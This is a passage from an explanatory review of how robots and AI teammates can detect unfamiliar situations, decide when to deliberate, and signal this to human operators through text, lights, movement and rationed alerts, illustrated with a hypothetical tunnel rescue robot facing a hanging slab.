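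*SAFE* argues against treating everything unfamiliar as a failure, since a general-purpose robot will constantly meet new tasks and can do some of them. In its simulations, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 80% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 67% of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. The learned detector fell only from 81% to 78%.

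Izzo and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared their router with the same learned detector on π0. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. The router scored 83.7% against the detector's 76.3% on the standard tasks, and 93.6% against 89.5% on the altered ones. The two studies calculate distance differently and use different test tasks, and each reported better results for its own method, so it is hard to say which approach handles novelty better.

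A failure detector raises an explicit alarm, but it does so when the robot is already going wrong, which may be too late. In one run shown in *SAFE*, the alarm goes off after the arm has missed its grasp and moved on to placing the object it isn't holding. The equivalent in the tunnel would be an alarm that goes off when the robot is already under the slab. The detector also doesn't start deliberation by itself, so engineers would have to connect the alarm to a planner.

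Newer detectors need less preparation. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines Mahalanobis distance in the model's last layer with a second detector that catches other kinds of failure, and it needs no examples of failed runs. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) looks for signs of trouble in the model's internal activations, a method that matched or beat monitoring by a separate vision-language model.

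### A separate supervisor

In SOFAI (short for "slow and fast AI"), a supervising module waits for a fast solver to propose something and then decides whether the proposal is good enough. As Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, every problem goes first to the fast solver, which draws on past experience and returns a solution with a confidence level. The supervisor makes a quick check. It accepts the solution if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, or if there is too little time or memory to do anything else. Otherwise it makes a more careful check and calls the slow solver only if

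expected reward (slow) − expected reward (fast) > expected cost of running the slow solver

This resembles the view that people plan when the extra reward justifies the effort. The slow solver runs only when the supervisor calls it, so the switch is an explicit event. The supervisor also has access to the reason for the switch, such as low confidence, and could include it in a message.

However, this rule is poorly suited to unfamiliar problems. The supervisor estimates rewards and costs from the solvers' past performance, and the 2021 design assumes enough past experience with exactly the same problem, which the teammate doesn't have for hanging slabs. When time is short, the supervisor also accepts the fast solution no matter how unfamiliar the problem is, so the teammate gets no deliberation signal.

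In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) replaced these estimates with a direct check of the answer. A fast language model proposes a solution and a program tests it. If the solution fails, the supervisor sends back the errors and the model tries again, up to 15 times in their experiments. If the model still hasn't succeeded, or has stopped improving, the supervisor calls a slower reasoning model.

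The combined system was tested on fixing programs with a planted bug and on graph colouring, where the solver has to colour a network of points so that no two linked points match. With 25 points, the combined system solved 42% of the colouring problems, while the reasoning model alone solved 2%. In debugging, it solved 70% against 37% in Python and 73% against 40% in C++. Both models had only 8 billion parameters, so these gaps are weak evidence about today's strongest reasoning models, but they do show that a weak model can gain a lot from a reliable checker.

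The call to the slow model is again explicit, but repeated failure triggers it, and that can happen on a familiar kind of problem. The call also comes late, because a system that has tried and rejected 15 candidates has arguably been deliberating for some time. The method also needs a checker for each kind of problem. A program can fail a test 15 times without doing harm, but it isn't safe for the robot to check whether the slab will hold by driving under it.

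A supervisor can also learn when to call the planner. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained one by reinforcement learning, giving it the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and an uncertainty score, along with their recent history. They withheld the raw state of the environment because, in an unfamiliar place, it would be as unfamiliar to the supervisor as to the fast policy, and the supervisor's choice would be no more trustworthy than the policy's. The uncertainty score measures how much several networks trained for the same job disagree. For example, the variance is 0.7 if three of them suggest steering 10, 11 and 12 degrees at a rubble pile, but 417 if they suggest −20, 5 and 30 degrees at the slab.

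With this input, the supervisor reached its goals sooner than agents that always reacted or always planned. It also called the planner less often as the fast policy improved. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) describes a similar process in SOFAI, where the slow solver's answers can help train the fast one. So a teammate should expect fewer signals over time, even in the same tunnel.

*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that visibly pauses when its fast policy's uncertainty passes a threshold. During the pause, a small language model writes a plan and a simulation checks that the plan is safe and complete. If the plan takes too long, the fast policy takes over again. In a grid game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, the average reward on the largest map was 1.00 with this system, compared with 0.79 with the fast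 policy alone. When the ice was slippery, it was 0.93 compared with 0.64.

This gives engineers several events to report: the wait begins, a plan takes control, or time runs out. The last would matter a lot to the tunnel operator, because it means the robot is about to fall back on cached behaviour in a situation it has already flagged as unfamiliar. A pause is not a reliable sign of deliberation, though, because the language model also plans in the background while the agent keeps moving. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model also keeps playing a game while a slower one reasons. A teammate watching only the movements of such systems might see no change.

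### One model that learns when to reason

Some newer systems have no supervisor. *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai et al., 2025) presents one such system, a single model that produces both the reasoning and the movements. At each step, the model first outputs a marker that opens either a passage of written reasoning or a short sequence of movements. The switch happens inside the model, but other software can detect it from the marker.

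Lin and colleagues taught the model when to reason by marking the moments in human demonstrations when a subtask ends, something goes wrong or a person needs to be involved. On three long tasks (cooking tomato and egg, preparing hotpot and mixing cocktails), the model succeeded 87% of the time, 30 percentage points more than π0 without reasoning and 24 more than a system that called a separate reasoning model at fixed intervals. It recovered from 8 of its 10 errors, compared with 8 of 14 for π0. The robot stands still for two or three seconds while it reasons.

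These markers don't indicate unfamiliar situations. In the tunnel, such a model might reason after every rubble pile because it had finished a subtask, yet drive straight at the slab because nothing had gone wrong. If each marker triggered a message, most of the messages would report routine planning. *Dreaming when Necessary* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that outputs separate markers for reasoning in words, mostly between subtasks, and for predicting images of what will happen next, mostly during delicate handling. It learned both markers from labels for the stage of the task, so they don't indicate unfamiliarity either.

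Training can also leave the choice to the model. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, did this for questions about images. They collected short, direct answers and long, reasoned ones, and rewarded correctness while penalising length. If both styles start with equal weight, the ideal share of direct answers to a question is

Z_direct / (Z_direct + Z_reasoned)

where each Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over answers in that style, and β sets how strongly differences in reward count. Where direct answers are usually right, they win because they are shorter. Where they usually fail, reasoning wins. The trained model reasoned on about 24% of the test questions. No separate component makes the decision, so it shows only in the form of the response, once the model has begun to write. Software could still recognise that form, but it would learn only that reasoning tends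 to pay off on such questions, not that the question was unlike anything in training.

Other designs have no switch to deliberation that a teammate could observe. The model in *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) reasons by updating internal numbers without writing any text, so a teammate has nothing to read. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Open Environments and Instructions*, use slow reasoning to draw lessons from records of a robot's earlier journeys and pass those lessons to its fast policy. This can help in unfamiliar buildings, but the robot never switches at a particular moment, so it has no event to report. Robots whose slow component runs at a fixed rate, regardless of the situation, also have no switch to report. Engineers would have to add a detector to get a deliberation signal from any of these designs.

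### Missed novelty and false alarms

Every detector that uses a threshold can make two kinds of error. It can mistake a novel situation for a familiar one, so the robot neither deliberates nor signals. Or it can flag a familiar situation as novel, so the robot stops and alerts its teammate for no reason. Lowering the threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common.

A detector can miss novelty when its input barely reflects what is new. The router in *Act, Think or Abstain* averages its image features over the whole picture and all cameras, so a strip of empty space under a slab might barely affect the score. Checking for disagreement between networks can also fail, because networks that all learned from rubble lying on the floor may all steer confidently for the gap. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) noticed that their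 detectors sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on what the cameras showed.

Their study also found many false alarms in unfamiliar conditions. Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs and sets its thresholds by conformal prediction. Its best scores reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. The researchers then changed the starting conditions. For instance, they crumpled the towel the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula next to it, or gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill when it had trained only with white and grey ones. With thresholds from familiar runs, most of their detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures.

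Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but nobody has such runs the first time a robot encounters a hanging slab. The statistical guarantee is therefore weakest when a deliberation signal is most needed. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) makes progress on this problem with a detector that sets limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On tasks the detector had not seen, the limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives tested.

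Some false alarms come from ordinary difficulty. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), on robots for chemistry laboratories, notes that grasping is always uncertain, even when it is going well. Its system therefore switches only when more than two components of the movement are uncertain at once. In its tests, considering a long window of recent moments delayed detection and raised more false alarms, while a short window was more likely to miss a brief but critical spell of uncertainty.

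How often a message is correct also depends on how often situations are novel. In the real-robot trial of *Act, Think or Abstain*, the router chose "think" or "abstain" in 56 of the 60 partly or fully novel runs and in 4 of the 30 familiar ones. If it had announced each of these choices, 56 of its 60 messages would have been correct. But two-thirds of the runs were novel by design. If only 50 of 1,000 obstacles were novel and the error rates stayed the same, the router would flag about 47 novel obstacles and about 127 familiar ones, so only about 27% of its messages would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13% to about 5%.

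## What should the signal say, and in what form?

Once a detector has flagged the hanging slab, engineers still have to decide what the robot should send its teammates. An operator can take in a warning light quickly but has to guess the rest, while a full record of the robot's planning could take longer to read than the planning took. Research on machine transparency helps engineers choose what to include between these extremes. Its experiments mostly concern machines that recommend plans, so they apply to a deliberation signal only by analogy.

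### Actions, reasons and outlook

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what a machine should disclose into three levels. They borrowed the idea from a theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. The levels are

1. what the machine is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions
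2. why it is doing it: its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account
3. what it expects: the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

A machine doesn't always have to disclose all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since a good display should make people trust an unreliable machine less.

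*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the main test of the levels. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each level of transparency, and in three of the eight the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Adding the agent's reasons increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding predictions and uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Response times and workload did not rise.

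So the third level mainly helped people turn down bad advice. This is encouraging for the tunnel, where the operator may also know things the robot doesn't, for example that water is rising in the side passage.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several later experiments, which had more mixed results. When researchers repeated the vehicle study with uncertainty as a separate condition, people again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer to respond. In another experiment, people worked with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour best when they saw all three levels, but adding uncertainty made no further difference.

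The same review describes two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. In the first, some participants saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason ("Dense Fog ahead"), and a third group saw the reason and the age of the information ("1 hour"). The reason alone made people less likely to accept bad recommendations out of complacency. Adding the age undid the benefit, possibly because people couldn't tell what an hour-old report of fog implied. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons seemed to hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone. Extra content is therefore useful only if the operator lacks it and can tell what to do with it.

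### Live displays and later explanations

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, which gives people a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives the logic or reasons behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. The National Academies committee expects people in fast-moving situations to make decisions mainly from the live display, while explanations improve their understanding for next time. It recommends that a system disclose, among other things, its mode, goals, plans and progress, and also how well it can handle the current situation and how it might go wrong.

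Under this division, "comparing options" belongs on the live display, and a detailed argument for the side passage can usually wait for the debrief. But the robot's criterion for choosing also belongs on the live display, because the operator can correct it only while the choice is still open.

According to the National Academies, researchers disagree about how much a live display can do. Some argue that systems that learn will need better live displays, because people's understanding of these systems will go out of date. Others think people under pressure will have no attention to spare, so designers should provide most of the information in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. A short deliberation signal needs both a live display and a briefing, because the operator has to learn beforehand what "comparing options" means.

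The committee also called for research on ways to "rapidly convey how and when AI behavior and underlying reasoning has changed". It was thinking mainly of systems that learn or receive software updates, but the need is similar when an AI changes how it reasons for only a minute.

### A message for the tunnel

As an illustration, the robot at the slab could send this one-line message:

> Unfamiliar obstacle. Comparing options, up to 60 seconds. Holding still.

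An operator who wanted more could open a fuller version. The right-hand column shows where each part fits in the three-level model.

| Part | Example wording | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What is unfamiliar | Slab hanging from roof, lower edge about 1 m above road. Training covered only rubble on the floor. | 2 |
| What the robot is doing | Comparing options. Usual response suspended. | 1 |
| Options | Drive under, lift edge with arm, or reverse to side passage. | 1 |
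| Criterion | Lowest risk of further collapse, then shortest time. | 2 |
| Time needed | Decision within 60 seconds. | 3 |
| Action meanwhile | Standing still 3 m from slab, arm folded. | 1 |
| What the operator can change | Rule out or add an option, change the criterion, or order a retreat now. | Not in the original model |

The last row comes from the idea of directability. The 2018 review extends the original model so that information flows both ways and the human can correct the machine's reasoning. In one of its examples, an agent reports that its plan respects constraints x, y and z, and the operator, who has better information, tells it to ignore z. In the tunnel, the operator might tell the robot to put speed first because someone is trapped behind the slab.

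The first row is probably the hardest to produce. A detector such as the router in *Act, Think or Abstain* outputs a score for the whole scene, which doesn't identify the slab as the cause. The robot would need a second component to describe what is different, and that component could be wrong. If it named the dust in the air as the cause, the operator might dismiss the warning. When the robot has only a score, reporting "scene unlike training" is more honest, though vaguer.

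A robot can report how long it needs more easily if engineers set a time limit than if it has to forecast the time. Its planner can't easily predict when it will find a good answer to a new problem, but it can stop after 60 seconds and report what it has. If the robot then falls back on its usual response, it should report that too.

The message also deliberately omits each option's chance of success, since estimates learned from rubble on the floor are least reliable here. It avoids describing the robot as likely to fail, because neither an unfamiliar situation nor deliberation implies that.

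### Choosing what to announce first

When a robot describes a plan aloud, the obvious approach is to go through the steps in order. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, show that this can be a poor choice. Their method starts from an estimate of what the listener already believes about the robot and selects the actions that would bring those beliefs closest to the truth. For a statement o, the information gained is

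gain(o) = log P(o | true plan) − log [average of P(o | plan)]

where the average runs over all the plans that the listener considers possible, weighted by how likely each seems. Suppose the listener thinks four plans are equally likely, and each either contains an action or doesn't. Mentioning an action found in all four gains log₂(1) − log₂(1) = 0 bits. Mentioning one found only in the true plan gains log₂(1) − log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, which is enough to single out that plan. An action that isn't in the true plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the method never selects a false statement.

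Persiani and Hellström tested this with ten people and 12 scenarios set in a simple on-screen warehouse. In each scenario, a robot had to collect two coloured objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read the robot's plan one action at a time, and at each step they picked its goal from three possibilities or said they didn't know. The actions appeared in plan order, in reverse order or ordered by how informative they were.

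In one example, the plan-order version began with "I will navigate to the central corridor", which reveals little about the goal. The informative version began with the two objects and the exit door. With the informative order, participants identified the goal correctly 85% of the time after reading 20% of the plan, about two actions. To do as well, they needed about half the plan in reverse order and nearly all of it in plan order. Reverse order worked better than plan order because the last actions in a plan tend to be closest to the goal.

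The study was small, and its robot had a finished plan, which a deliberating robot doesn't have. The method also assumes that the listener knows what the robot can do and that the robot has a good model of the listener's beliefs. Still, the general principle applies here, so the signal should start with whatever differs most from what the listener would otherwise expect. The operator expects the robot to steer for the gap, so "holding still, may reverse" is a better opening than "obstacle ahead, camera active".

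### Turning hesitation into movement

A robot can also signal with its body. Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, studied how people falter when they reach for the same thing as someone else. They recorded arm movements with and without hesitation, and viewers recognised hesitation when a robot arm copied the hesitant ones. The researchers then used the pattern of acceleration in the human movements to specify a robot trajectory, the acceleration-based hesitation profile, which engineers can use to make a robot falter partway through a reach. They also tested whether people could tell this from an abrupt stop.

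*Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* later used such gestures to let a person and a robot settle who should go first. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) studied a gesture for wheeled or tracked robots, a small backward movement that helps settle who passes first at a bottleneck.

These gestures developed as ways to let others go first, so a rescuer walking behind the robot in the tunnel might take a hesitant movement as an invitation to go ahead, towards the slab. Because backing off is also one of the robot's real options, someone who saw it roll back half a metre couldn't tell whether it was signalling doubt or had already chosen the side passage.

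Two recent projects try to make such movements more precise. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) recruited 14 dancers to show slight, significant and extreme hesitancy. Eleven of them guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks, producing 66 recorded movements. The start and the target stayed the same, so differences between recordings should mostly reflect hesitancy. The recordings could help engineers build a robot with adjustable hesitancy, but the study didn't test whether onlookers can tell the three levels apart.

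Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, did test onlookers. They describe uncertain movement by how far the robot commits to its goal and how much of its movement it spends on watching and checking. To calculate these, they split the velocity of the robot's hand, v, into a part along the line to the target and a part at right angles to it. If ĝ is the direction of the target, the robot closes in at a speed of

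ρ = v · ĝ

A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second, at 60 degrees to the straight line between it and the target, approaches the target at 0.25 metres per second and moves around it at about 0.43 metres per second. A confident robot keeps moving straight towards the target. A curious one also circles the target to look from other angles, while a hesitant one moves forwards, stops and backs away, sometimes several times.

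Fifty-five people watched four animations of a robot arm and chose the state that best described each.

| Intended state | Movement | Viewers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach with one pause | 47 (85%) |
| Curious | Approach with sideways looks and two pauses | 29 (53%) |
| Hesitant | Slow approach with five pauses and three small retreats | 34 (62%) |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 (69%) |

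Thirteen viewers took the curious robot for a hesitant one, and 14 took the hesitant robot for a fearful one. The true recognition rates may be lower than the measured ones, because viewers saw all four animations together and could work out some answers by elimination. In side-by-side comparisons, 54 people found the robot more hesitant when it made more retreats, and one found it less hesitant. With longer pauses, 36 found it more hesitant and 5 found it less hesitant.

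A deliberating robot would probably look curious or hesitant. Confusing the two would do little harm, since either would show a rescuer that the robot hasn't settled on an action. But neither shows what the robot is unsure about or how long it will take to decide. Bector and colleagues expect most of these movements to work on other kinds of robot, but they haven't tested this. Shuffling back and forth would also be risky under a loose roof.

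### What passers-by made of a stuck robot

People in public may not notice these signals at all. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) secretly controlled a robot from nearby. It looked like a delivery vehicle, and they drove it around a university campus and stopped it in front of a puddle full of leaves. A pair of lenses on the robot flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw an explanation, a request for help and a picture with the confusing object highlighted.

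The robot spent 15.5 hours at three locations, and passers-by helped it 29 times. The foot traffic the researchers measured implies that about 13,000 people walked past. When few people stopped, the researchers added a small flag that waved, turned and pointed, and later a two-note beep. The flag drew little extra attention. The beep made more people look but did not lead to a significant increase in help.

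Interviews help explain why 21 people noticed the robot but walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help. Two thought the flag was a greeting, and three took the beep as a general call for attention or a warning not to bump into the robot. Nine others understood it was in trouble but left it alone, often because it belonged to someone else or they felt unqualified to help. Two people who did help said they understood the request only from the beep and the flag together.

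The words worked much better. In 27 of the 29 cases, people read the message behind the lenses and then helped, usually by telling the robot it was safe to continue. These people had already chosen to stop, so the figure doesn't show how well the message would work on everyone. Displaying doubt didn't seem to put people off, since ten said they trusted the robot more and only one trusted it less, though none of them depended on the robot.

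The tunnel operator works with the robot and would learn its signals in advance, so the low response rate doesn't apply here. The misreadings might still occur, particularly among rescuers from another team who have never seen the robot.

### Text, speech, lights and movement

The best form depends partly on where the teammate is. The operator at the entrance sees the tunnel through the robot's camera. If the robot sways or flashes a light, the operator may see only a shaking picture or a flicker on the wall. Text and speech can reach the operator by radio, while lights and movement mainly help people near the robot.

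| Form | Speed | Precision | Attention needed | Main risk of misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Seconds to read, but stays available | High | Eyes on a screen | The reader misses it or reads an old message as current |
| Speech | As long as the sentence takes | High | Hearing, in competition with radio traffic | The listener mishears it or misses part of it |
| Lights | Almost immediate | Low, one meaning per colour or pattern | A glance, if the person knows the code | The person doesn't know the code |
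| Movement | Several seconds for a pattern | Low to moderate | Continuous watching | The person takes it for a fault, a greeting or giving way |

The entries for speech and lights are inferences from how those channels work, but some evidence supports the others. Bector and colleagues point out that displays can give exact quantities but require people to look at them, which is a drawback when a physical task divides their attention. Busy people may also miss subtle movements. *But where are you going*, a study of robots in real workplaces, cites evidence that the exact speed profile of a movement may matter less to onlookers than its total duration.

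A signal in words can still be vague. In an experiment that Bector and colleagues describe, people's interpretations of phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" did not perfectly match numerical probabilities. So it is safer for an AI teammate to say "up to 60 seconds" than "shortly".

The forms can also work together. Yu and colleagues recommend using gestures for simple purposes, such as attracting attention, and adding sound or other signals to make the meaning clear. In the tunnel, a short tone could direct the operator to the one-line message, and an amber light could warn the rescuer behind the robot not to walk past it. The rescuer doesn't need to know which options the robot is comparing.

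### Why a pause is not enough

A pause alone doesn't show whether the robot is thinking, has failed or has lost its connection, though it would be the easiest signal to give because the robot often has to stop anyway. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues note that people may see a pause as caution in one setting and as a malfunction in another. Bector and colleagues left complete stillness out of their test because they didn't think it could work as a distinct signal.

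The formula for choosing what to announce gives the same answer. Suppose the robot appears to have stopped and the operator thinks four explanations are equally likely: it is deliberating, a track has jammed, the computer has frozen or the radio link has dropped. All four would look like a stop, so the operator gets 0 bits of information about the cause from the stop, but 2 bits from a fresh message that only a working planner could send.

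A hesitation in speech can cover a short delay. *Interactive Hesitation Synthesis* describes a speaking system that stalls by stretching a sound, then pausing for up to a second, then adding a filler such as "um". This would sound natural for a couple of seconds but not for a minute.

During a longer wait, even a clear message can become outdated. If the robot's computer freezes just after sending "comparing options", those words stay on the operator's screen, and an amber light may stay lit too. The planner should therefore keep sending updates, such as a countdown that advances only while the planner is running. The screen should also show the age of the last update, so the operator can see when updates have stopped and check the robot and the radio link.

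## When is a signal worth the interruption?

The robot's one-line message takes only a few seconds to read, but the operator has to stop doing something else to read it, such as guiding a stretcher party over the radio. The robot should therefore send a deliberation signal only when

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the operator needs to act, B is the benefit of being ready and C is the cost of the interruption.

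Suppose that dealing with a message takes 15 seconds and that being ready saves two minutes whenever the operator needs to act. The message is worth sending if p is above 15/120, or 12.5%. At the spilled tyres, p is close to zero because the robot can drive round them without help, so it should stay silent even though the pile is out of distribution. At the hanging slab, a rescuer may be standing where the robot is about to reverse, so being ready is worth far more than two minutes and even a small p justifies the message.

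Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, give a fuller version of this rule, which they first published in 1999 for email alerts. Software can't be sure what a person is doing, so it averages the cost of interrupting over the possibilities:

C = Σ (cost of interrupting activity j) × (probability of activity j)

If an interruption is as bad as losing 5 seconds when the operator is watching the map and 60 seconds when the operator is speaking on the radio, and there is a 30% chance that the operator is on the radio, then C is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 21.5 seconds.

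In their version, the benefit of a message depends on when the person would have found out anyway. If the operator checks the robot's camera every ten seconds, they learn the news at most ten seconds sooner. If the operator has turned to another task for five minutes, they could learn it nearly five minutes sooner. So the same event can be worth a message at one moment and not at another.

### Rare events and false alarms

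Where novel situations are rare, most signals from the router in *Act, Think or Abstain* would be false, and the same can be true of a detector with far fewer false alarms. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions, of which 50 are truly novel. Its detector catches 90% of the novel ones and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest. The robot then sends

- 50 × 0.90 = 45 true signals
- 9,950 × 0.02 = 199 false signals.

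Only 45 of the 244 signals, about 18%, are true. At 15 seconds each, the signals take up 61 minutes of the operator's attention, and false alarms account for about 50 of those minutes.

By the rule above, these signals are barely worth sending if every novel situation requires the operator to act. The average signal then saves the operator 0.18 × 120 ≈ 22 seconds and takes up 15. But if only half of the novel situations require action, the average saving drops to 11 seconds and the operator is better off without the signals.

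Catching more novel situations would barely change this. A detector that caught all 50 would still send 199 false signals, and only 20% of its signals would be true. To make half the signals true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.45%. They could also make each signal quicker to check by having the robot show a small amber mark on the map. If each mark took two seconds to check, the 244 signals would take about eight minutes in total, and a signal would be worth sending at any p above 1.7%.

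False alarms can also cause alert fatigue, the tendency to respond more slowly, or stop responding, after many alerts that needed no action. If the operator starts to ignore half of the messages at random, only about 22 of the 50 novel situations will get any attention, which is no better than if the detector had missed more than half of them.

Rationing messages is one way to limit fatigue. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests how well language-model agents use a fixed budget of the user's attention on each task, and it measures the demand on the user by more than the number of questions. A budget makes a system save its messages for the cases that matter most. Applying one to every message in the tunnel would be dangerous, though, because a robot that had used up its budget on dust clouds would give no warning about the slab. Warnings that affect someone's safety should not count towards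 the limit.

### Why fixed thresholds get the timing wrong

Many robots use a fixed rule to decide when to alert people. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) used a typical one as a baseline. Under that rule, the robot raised an alert if it moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new area in 10 seconds.

In the tunnel, this rule could trigger a signal too early or too late. A robot inching through a tight gap may map nothing new for 10 seconds, even though it would be through in another five. At the slab, a robot that stops to deliberate can detect immediately that it has stopped, but the operator gets no signal for at least 10 seconds. And if the robot treats the space under the slab as an ordinary gap and drives in at its usual speed, the rule triggers no signal, because the robot is still moving and mapping new ground.

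A longer wait would reduce needless alerts but delay useful ones. A threshold on a novelty score has the same weakness, because the score doesn't show whether the robot will cope by itself or whether the operator could help.

A fixed rule also doesn't account for how busy the operator is. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on alerts, reports that people find interruptions less disruptive at some points in a task than at others. It describes a compromise called bounded deferral, in which the system holds a message while the person is busy but delivers it anyway after a set maximum time. The tunnel robot could hold its "comparing options" signal for up to 20 seconds while the operator finishes a radio call, as long as it stands still and nobody is near it. If a rescuer is close behind, the robot should send the signal immediately.

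### A robot that learned when to ask

Jiang and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a learned policy. Their robot explores tunnel-like spaces by itself, and a remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map for it to drive to. At each step, the policy chooses whether to continue or ask for help, based on maps of the ground nearby and the recent history of the robot's speed, movement, explored area and alerts.

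From this history, a neural network makes two predictions:

1. how much progress the robot will make alone
2. how useful the operator's help will be.

The researchers took the correct answers for both predictions from recorded missions. For the first, they measured the robot's progress while it was driving without help, and for the second, they measured how much new area it explored after someone intervened. The predictions are extra training targets that shape what the network learns, and they don't trigger alerts directly. A third output estimates the long-run value of asking and of carrying on, like the Q values for the rat's lever and magazine, and the robot takes whichever option has the higher value.

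The reward in training is +1 for each step that explores new ground and −1 for each step that doesn't. When an alert leads to a useful intervention, the reward is

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δarea))

where Δarea is the newly explored area in square metres. A gain of 1 square metre earns about 8.3 and a gain of 10 earns about 11, so the policy learns mainly to ask when help will make some difference. It loses a point if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody helps and the robot gets going by itself. If nobody helps and the robot stays stuck, it gains a point, because the alert was justified. None of these terms charges for the operator's time when the help works. In terms of the basic rule, the policy learns a good deal about p and B but very little about C.

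The researchers trained the policy on 134 simulated missions, then tested it on new maps with simulated operators modelled on 27 real people. They ran 50 trials with expert-like operators and 50 with novice-like ones. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that used the two predictions directly, asking for help whenever expected progress was below one cut-off and expected usefulness was above another.

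| Simulated operator | Alert rule | Area explored (m²) | Recovery time (s) | Area per alert (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Fixed thresholds | 199 | 70.5 | 8.3 |
| Expert | Cut-offs on the two predictions | 219 | 43.8 | 14.6 |
| Expert | Learned policy | 232 | 29.1 | 21.1 |
| Novice | Fixed thresholds | 190 | 100.6 | 4.7 |
| Novice | Cut-offs on the two predictions | 205 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| Novice | Learned policy | 217 | 41.2 | 16.7 |

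The simple rule achieved more than half of the improvement in explored area. This is useful for engineers because two predictions with cut-offs are much easier to inspect than a learned policy. The researchers also replayed 40 situations with and without human help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. This suggests that the help caused at least some of the progress after an intervention.

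They then ran a trial with 20 people and a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, in an outdoor area with narrow passages and obstacles. Each person supervised three ten-minute missions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. Throughout each mission, the participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so that an alert could interrupt other work.

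| Average per mission | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more and sent 37% fewer alerts with the learned policy than with fixed thresholds. Very roughly, four alerts per mission produced no useful result, compared with nine under the fixed rule. Workload was also significantly lower. Recovery was three seconds faster on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

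The differences in trust were not statistically significant either, and people rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, so their ratings would not have shown which alerts worked better. Jiang and colleagues suggest the fixed rule may have seemed trustworthy because it reacted to things people already recognise as trouble, such as a stopped robot.

Workload was highest when there were no alerts. Participants explained that without alerts they had to keep checking on the robot, and that alerts helped most when they were focused on the photographs. An interruption therefore has to be weighed against the effort of constant watching, which a reliable signal can save. It saves that effort only if people can assume that all is well when there is no alert, which would be unsafe if the detector missed novel situations.

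These alerts were requests for help, not deliberation signals. The robot asked because it was making poor progress and a person could probably improve matters, whether or not it had met anything new or begun to weigh options. A deliberation signal can be valuable even when the operator can't help, because a rescuer may only need to step aside. To adapt the method, engineers would have to estimate how much it will matter that someone was ready, instead of how useful help will be, and the missions Jiang and colleagues recorded don't contain that information.

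The alert policy would also need a separate novelty detector that could override it, because its predictions come from past missions and may be wrong at the slab. The trial was small, with mostly novice operators and only one kind of task, so it can't show how experienced operators would respond to such alerts.

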